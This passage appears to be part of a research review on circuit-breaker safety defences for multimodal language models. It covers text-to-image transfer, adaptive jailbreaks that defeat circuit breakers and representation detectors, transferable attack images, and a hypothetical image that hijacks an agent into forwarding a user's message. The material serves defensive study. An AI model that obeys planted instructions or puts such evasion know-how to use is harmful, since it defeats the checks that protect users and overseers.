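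*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* reports that, with the same unsafe image and intent, openly harmful wording moved the representations much further towards refusal than harmless wording did. A circuit breaker that relies on similar cues in the prompt would get little signal from a harmless-sounding question.

### Training on text compared with training on pairs

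Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked in *VLSBench* why training on text alone had done so well in earlier tests of image safety, and found that the wording of the request usually revealed the harm. In four existing test sets, a safety classifier judged almost every harmful pair to be harmful from the text alone. The difference was less than one percentage point in each set. One of these sets was JailBreakV, on which Chakraborty and colleagues had reported good results for text-only unlearning. The Chameleon test has the same limitation, since all its requests were complete in text.

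Hu and colleagues then built a set of 2,241 pairs with harmless wording. The table shows the share of safe replies after different kinds of training, with ranges where they tried several methods.

| Training | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6% | 13.8% |
| Text only | 11.7–14.0% | 67.4% |
| Images and text | 21.3–35.5% | 78.4% |

The paper concludes that training on images and text is better than training on text alone when the wording doesn't reveal the harm. That is true of both models, but on Qwen2-VL, training on text alone produced more than four-fifths of the improvement. The methods, none of which was rerouting, also used different training sets, so differences in the harms covered may explain part of the gap.

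The same study casts doubt on text-only unlearning. Chakraborty and colleagues had reported that their method caused almost no loss of ability, but when Hu and colleagues applied it to LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model scored zero on two tests of general ability because it kept repeating itself. A model that can only repeat itself also looks very safe, so this kind of damage may explain some of the apparent transfer from text to images.

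A small training set can help a great deal if it covers the kind of harm being tested. Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026), in *Compositional Unalignment*, took 700 ordinary photos and wrote two requests for each, one harmless and one harmful only in combination with the photo. Training on these 1,400 examples raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's share of safe replies on SIUO, a benchmark of such harmful combinations, from 26.3% to 69.5%. Refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 0.2% to 7.0%. This suggests that lack of coverage was a large part of the problem, but the examples included images, so the study can't rule out that training on images also contributed to the gain. Repeating the training with written descriptions in place of the photos would help to separate the two explanations.

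*SIA* (2025) got a similar improvement on SIUO without any training, by having the model infer the user's likely intent before answering. Gemma 3 4B's share of safe replies rose from 28.1% to 62.3%. Some unsafe replies therefore occur because models don't use information they already contain.

### Changed labels and planted instructions

Some attacks change how a model labels an image rather than making it produce harmful text, and Zou and colleagues exclude these from their claims. For example, an attacker might alter a banned image so that a moderation system labels it "allowed". The system routinely and correctly gives acceptable images the same label, so a circuit breaker can't treat the word as harmful without disrupting correct labels.

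Instructions planted in images present much the same problem. An AI agent is a model that acts for a user, for example by clicking buttons or sending email, and many agents read the screen through screenshots. Suppose a web page contains an image that tells the agent to forward the user's latest message to a stranger. If the agent obeys, it produces the same command as if the user had asked. The command is harmful only because of who gave the instruction. There is no reason to expect a breaker trained on harmful answers to trigger, unless the planted instruction asks for something harmful in itself, such as a scam email.

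These attacks can work well. *VPI-Bench* (2025) planted instructions in web pages across 306 test cases and found success rates of up to 51% against agents that control a whole computer and up to 100% against agents that control a browser. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used optimised image patches instead and succeeded from start to finish in 20.3% of 600 cases. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) reports successful attacks on leading models by an attacker who could only send inputs and read replies.

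The defence fails mainly because its training data did not cover planted instructions, which also work in plain text. Images may add to the problem, since *Repeat-After-Me* found that an instruction in an image could make a text attack succeed where the text alone had failed.

Developers could extend coverage by training on a different target. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026) trained classifiers to tell the internal states of hijacked agents from those of agents still following their user. A system can use these classifiers to stop a hijacked agent before it acts, even if the action looks ordinary. This method monitors internal states but does not reroute them. *CounterSteer* (2026) addresses planted instructions by steering the model's activations. There seems to be no published test of rerouting against instructions planted in images.

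### The agent experiment

Zou and colleagues tested circuit breakers on an agent, but only with harmful requests that the user made openly, not with planted instructions. They gave Llama-3-8B 100 requests for harmful function calls (function calls are the structured commands an agent uses to act). In a second test, they forced each reply to begin with a function name, which works like prefilling.

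| Model | Complied with request | Complied under forced function call |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58% | 82% |
| With safety prompt | 29% | 78% |
| With circuit breaker | 8% | 14% |

The model's score on a test of ordinary function calling rose slightly, from 74.8 to 76.0. The training set included harmful function calls, along with harmless ones in the retain set. The researchers removed harmful examples that closely resembled the test, so the breaker had to generalise to new requests. But because its training included function calls, the experiment doesn't show whether it could generalise from ordinary text to actions.

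In the paper's sample request, the user wants to email someone about a fake lottery win. The function call would contain the scam message, so even a breaker trained only on ordinary text might have detected it. A request to delete a colleague's files would be a harder test, because the command contains no harmful prose. Agents also tend to work over many steps, but Zou and colleagues focused on single-turn conversations.

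### Audio

Searches of the literature found no published test of circuit breakers on audio, but researchers have tried related defences. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) describes one method that reshapes a model's representations during training and another that steers them towards refusal while the model runs.

*AEGIS* (2026) examined six audio models and found that successful jailbreaks often left signs of risk in a model's internal states without causing it to refuse. Wei and colleagues found the same pattern with images. AEGIS estimates the risk from a middle layer and intervenes when it is high, and the paper reports that this also worked on kinds of jailbreak that AEGIS was not trained on. A circuit breaker might protect against audio attacks too if it could respond to the same signs.

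It is uncertain how much these defences hinder ordinary users. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared current audio defences and found that stronger protection left models less useful on harmless requests.

A plain recording of a written request contains the same words. If a circuit breaker stopped the written request but not the recording, the failure would clearly be due to the change in modality. Ordinary text-to-speech software could produce the recordings, so the test would be easy to run.

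## Whether the protection survives attackers who adapt to it

A circuit breaker trained on text can't carry over more protection to images than it provides on text. Zou and colleagues' own tests suggested strong protection, with an average attack success rate (ASR) of 3.8% on Llama-3-8B. But most of the attacks in those tests were standard ones that didn't account for the defence. Outside researchers have since tried attackers with more freedom, more patience or knowledge of the defence, and these attackers succeeded far more often.

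### Outside tests on text

Schwinn and Geisler (2024) gave the attacker the model's weights and free control of its input embeddings, the vectors that normally represent a prompt's words. According to *Revisiting JBShield*, this attacker succeeded 100% of the time on both released circuit-breaker models. Zou and colleagues had reported success rates of 9.6% and 15.7% for an attack of the same kind.

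Human attackers needed much less access. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, gave experienced testers only a chat window. Over several turns of conversation, the testers got harmful answers to 51.7% of 240 requests from Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers, while six automated attacks combined succeeded on 8.3%. The testers succeeded more often (70.4%) against Cygnet, a version of Llama-3-8B in which Gray Swan AI combined circuit breakers with other representation-based training. In the developers' own tests, only the input-embedding attack had succeeded against Cygnet.

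In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who has plenty of computing power and adapts to the defence. Their automated text attack had a 100% success rate on HarmBench against circuit breakers, and their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences they tested. They group circuit breakers with defences trained on known attacks, and attribute the failure to that training. This explanation doesn't fit, because the circuit-breaker training set contains harmful answers and no jailbreaks, but that doesn't affect the measured success rate.

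Attackers can also evade detectors that read representations. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar, who did not work on JBShield itself, designed an attack that beat the detector up to 53.4% of the time. When JBShield also adjusted the model's activations, the attack still worked up to 30.7% of the time. Derya and Sunar cite earlier work by Bailey and colleagues that got past several leading defences of this type. The general finding is that attackers can evade representation-level defences once they take them into account.

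### A gap in the argument for transfer

The case for transfer assumes that the circuit breaker acts where the representation of a harmful answer forms, and that an attacker can't reach the same answer through other representations. At least one of these assumptions fails whenever an attack gets a usable harmful answer out of a defended model, which at a 100% success rate means on every request in the test.

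A weaker version of the argument is still plausible. Ordinary attacks may tend to produce similar representations, so a circuit breaker trained on harmful answers would stop most of them, whether they use text or images. This would be enough to explain the result on Chameleon, where the attack was ordinary.

A defence can also transfer perfectly from text to images and still give no protection. If an adaptive attacker succeeds every time with both, images are no more dangerous than text, but the model is vulnerable to either. Someone who can upload a picture can nearly always type as well, so an attacker with a working text attack doesn't need the picture.

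### From embeddings to images in adapter-based models

In a model like LLaVA, an attacker who can only change the image is limited to embeddings that an image can produce, while Schwinn and Geisler's attacker could choose any embeddings.

If no embeddings could defeat the circuit breaker, no picture could either, and Zou and colleagues' low rates suggested that such embeddings were at least hard to find. Schwinn and Geisler removed this reassurance about the defence by showing that an attacker can reliably find them, though they didn't prove that any picture produces them.

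LLaVA-1.5 converts each image from 338,688 numbers (336 by 336 pixels with three colour values each) into about 2.36 million (576 vectors of 4,096 numbers). Images can therefore produce only a small fraction of the possible embeddings, and the embeddings that defeat a circuit breaker may all be ones that no image can produce.

But an attacker with 338,688 numbers to adjust can still produce many different embeddings, and on undefended models these evidently include successful ones. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, optimised images against 30 models one at a time and succeeded on every one. A circuit breaker presumably makes successful embeddings rarer, so the limit on which embeddings an image can produce could matter more on a defended model.

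The only figure for a defended adapter-based model is the 14.3% attack success rate that Zou and colleagues measured on LLaVA-NeXT. It deserves some of the same doubt as the 15.7% they measured for the embedding attack on Mistral-7B, the language model inside LLaVA-NeXT, because both attacks tried to make the model begin by agreeing, and a modified embedding attack later reached 100%. A stronger image attack might also succeed much more often, or the image encoder might limit it. We can't tell which from their experiment.

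### Discrete tokens and the Chameleon figures

Chameleon limits the attacker further because it turns images into discrete tokens, so the language model only receives embeddings from a finite list. If the embedding that would defeat the circuit breaker isn't on that list, no image can deliver it.

This puts pictures in much the same position as text, which also consists of tokens from a fixed list. Text attacks have beaten circuit breakers, so discrete tokens provide little assurance that the defence will hold. A picture also gives the attacker 1,024 tokens to work with, while the text attack that Rando and colleagues used for comparison had 20.

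Rando and colleagues measured success rates of 0% to 4% for images made for each request on the defended Chameleon. They used a smooth stand-in for the tokeniser, so in this respect the test was harder for the defence than a real upload would be.

In another respect the test was too easy, because the attack tried only to make the model begin its reply agreeably and was not adapted to how circuit breakers work. *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a post published days after Gray Swan AI released its models, tested text attacks on one of them. It found the model only moderately vulnerable to attacks that aimed for a different opening, but highly vulnerable to an attack guided by the model's internal activations.

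The two errors have opposite effects, and there is no way to tell which is larger. The Chameleon figures show that text-only training stopped a generic image attack that worked about 70% of the time without it. They don't establish an upper limit on what an attacker who designs images to defeat the circuit breaker could achieve.

### Who could make such an image

An attacker normally needs a model's weights to optimise an image directly against it. Anyone with suitable hardware can do this with an open model. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers, the attacker has to make the image using another model and hope that it also works on the company's model.

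In 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues studied more than 40 vision-language models and found that attack images almost never worked on a model they weren't made for, even one with the same image encoder or the same language model. Optimising an image against eight models at once didn't help it work on others. In Rando and colleagues' tests that year, reusable images made on Chameleon raised the attack success rate on a LLaVA model only from 8.8% to 10.0%, while the best text string made on Chameleon raised it to 41.3%.

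Image attacks did transfer between closely related models. Schaeffer and colleagues compared four models that shared the same starting weights but differed in how much training data they had seen, and scored the replies for how harmful and useful they were. With an image made on one model, replies scored about 87.5% on that model and between 40% and 60% on its relatives, compared with about 15% before the attack. When they optimised an image against eight close relatives of a target, it worked on most targets nearly as well as one optimised against the target itself. A company that hosts a lightly modified copy of a public model is therefore more exposed than one whose model has no public relatives.

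Work from 2026 has made it more practical to reuse attack images on other models. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, a single image raised the average attack success rate from 6% to 52% on five open models that were not used to make it. In *Seeing No Evil* (2026), images made on an open model succeeded 17% to 35% of the time on three commercial models from 2024.

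### Is free control of embeddings realistic?

Zou and colleagues call the input-embedding attack "unrealistically strong" as a threat to language models. They are right about hosted models, because users can send only text and files, but the attack is realistic against open models, because anyone who downloads the weights can feed in whatever vectors they like.

The reply also covers only one of the failures. Hosting a model did not stop Li and colleagues' testers, who succeeded on about half of the requests without access to weights or output probabilities and without being able to write the beginning of the model's response.

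Hosting a model helps more against optimised images, because the attacker can't access its gradients when the weights are private. But a model without a circuit breaker would have the same protection. This protection also weakens as attack images become easier to reuse.

### Is it enough to raise the attacker's costs?

A defence can be worth having even if determined attackers get through, because most people give up sooner. The human tests offer some support for this, since testers succeeded on 51.7% of requests against circuit breakers, compared with 75.4% and 87.9% against two other defences built on the same base model.

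A successful attack on the circuit-breaker model took 13.9 minutes on average, which isn't long for someone who wants one dangerous answer. Li and colleagues give no results for the undefended model, so their figures don't show how much of that time the circuit breaker added.

Nasr and colleagues argue that making attacks harder doesn't make a defence secure unless the attacks need more resources than anyone has. In their view, a defence that can be broken with a day of computing on ordinary hardware isn't secure. This standard seems right for requests for help building a weapon, where one success could be a disaster, but it is too strict for insults or petty fraud, where stopping most attempts prevents most of the harm.

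Images weaken the argument that a defence helps by making attacks take more work, because an attacker may have to do that work only once, and anyone can then copy the image file. One image got harmful answers from the defended Chameleon to 8 of 80 requests that the image wasn't made for.

The defence also causes problems for ordinary users. *Breaking Circuit Breakers* reports that the refusal rate on harmless prompts from OR-Bench rose from 4% to 38.5%. Some of the human testers complained that a single gibberish reply spoiled the rest of the conversation, so they had to start again. If a circuit breaker mainly delays attackers, developers have to weigh that delay against these problems.

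### Does it help to detect a triggered breaker?

A provider could watch for the sharp change in activations when a circuit breaker triggers, then stop the reply and show a warning. Zou and colleagues suggest this, and Cygnet's chat website did something similar, ending the conversation as soon as the breaker triggered. Li and colleagues used Cygnet through a programming interface that let them continue after the breaker triggered, so their results show how much the cut-off would have added.

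Testers succeeded on 169 of the 240 requests before the breaker triggered, and on another 17 only afterwards. Ending the conversation when the breaker triggered would therefore have prevented 17 of the 186 successes, or about 9%.

That comparison treats each success separately, but a provider can also look at a user's whole history. The testers could make unlimited attempts within 30 minutes, whereas a provider could limit or suspend accounts that repeatedly trigger the breaker. This would hinder anyone who has to experiment on the hosted model, but it would do little against someone who perfects an image on another model and uploads it once.

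Zou and colleagues propose combining circuit breakers with harmfulness probes, but they tested the probes only on attackers who didn't know about them. Nasr and colleagues tested four detectors meant to catch instructions planted in text, and let the attacker see each detector's scores. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth. Combining several detectors didn't solve the problem either. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks, and that seems to be what probes would add to a circuit breaker.

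### A detector rebuilt after it failed

In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar report a more encouraging result for Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), the replacement they built after defeating JBShield. JBShield runs each of its two checks at a single layer and flags a prompt only if both are triggered, so an attacker has to fool only one. RTV makes a single decision based on several layers together.

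For each prompt, RTV measures how closely the activations line up with the model's refusal direction at three layers and at each of the last five tokens. This gives a list f of 15 numbers. It then calculates how unusual the list is:

d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here μ is the average list for a set of ordinary prompts, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the numbers normally vary and how they vary together. This measure, the Mahalanobis distance, expresses a list's difference from the average in units of normal variation. If the list had only one number, with an average of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.05, a value of 0.35 would be at a distance of 3.

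RTV measures how far a prompt is from typical harmless prompts and from typical harmful ones, and flags it if both distances are too large. An undisguised harmful request therefore passes, and the model's refusal training has to deal with it. The idea is that a jailbreak has to weaken the model's signs of refusal, but can't easily make every layer look as it would for a harmless prompt.

Derya and Sunar set RTV's threshold to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts, which would mean many false alarms for a popular service. At that setting, RTV caught all 164 prompts they had built to evade JBShield. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it caught 133. Its detection rate on standard attacks was mixed.

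| Attack | JBShield | RTV |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98% | 88% |
| AutoDAN | 97% | 72% |
| PAIR | 77% | 58% |
| Translation into Zulu | 99% | 100% |
| Attack designed against JBShield | about 0% | 100% |

JBShield had an advantage on the standard attacks because its developers calibrate it with examples of each one, while RTV uses no jailbreaks. Still, RTV missed 42% of PAIR prompts, which read like normal language and produce activations close to those of harmless prompts.

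Derya and Sunar then attacked RTV with full knowledge of how it works, including its threshold. The better of their two attacks succeeded on 7 of 100 requests and took about 13 times as many search steps as their attack on JBShield. The attacker could usually get the model to comply, but could rarely evade the detector at the same time.

This is a much better test than most defences get, though it has limits. The search stopped after 600 steps per request and used 514.5 on average, so many attempts reached the limit. Successful attempts took only 181 steps on average, which suggests that a longer search would add few successes, but the paper doesn't report one. Derya and Sunar tested their own defence, as Zou and colleagues did in 2024. Derya and Sunar also used only one model, Llama-3-8B, and left input-embedding attacks to future work. Attacks of that kind later defeated circuit breakers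 completely.

RTV was tested only on text. It might need recalibrating for images, because adding an image to a prompt can shift a model's activations away from those of text alone. A detector calibrated only on text might rate a harmless holiday photo just as unusual as a jailbreak.
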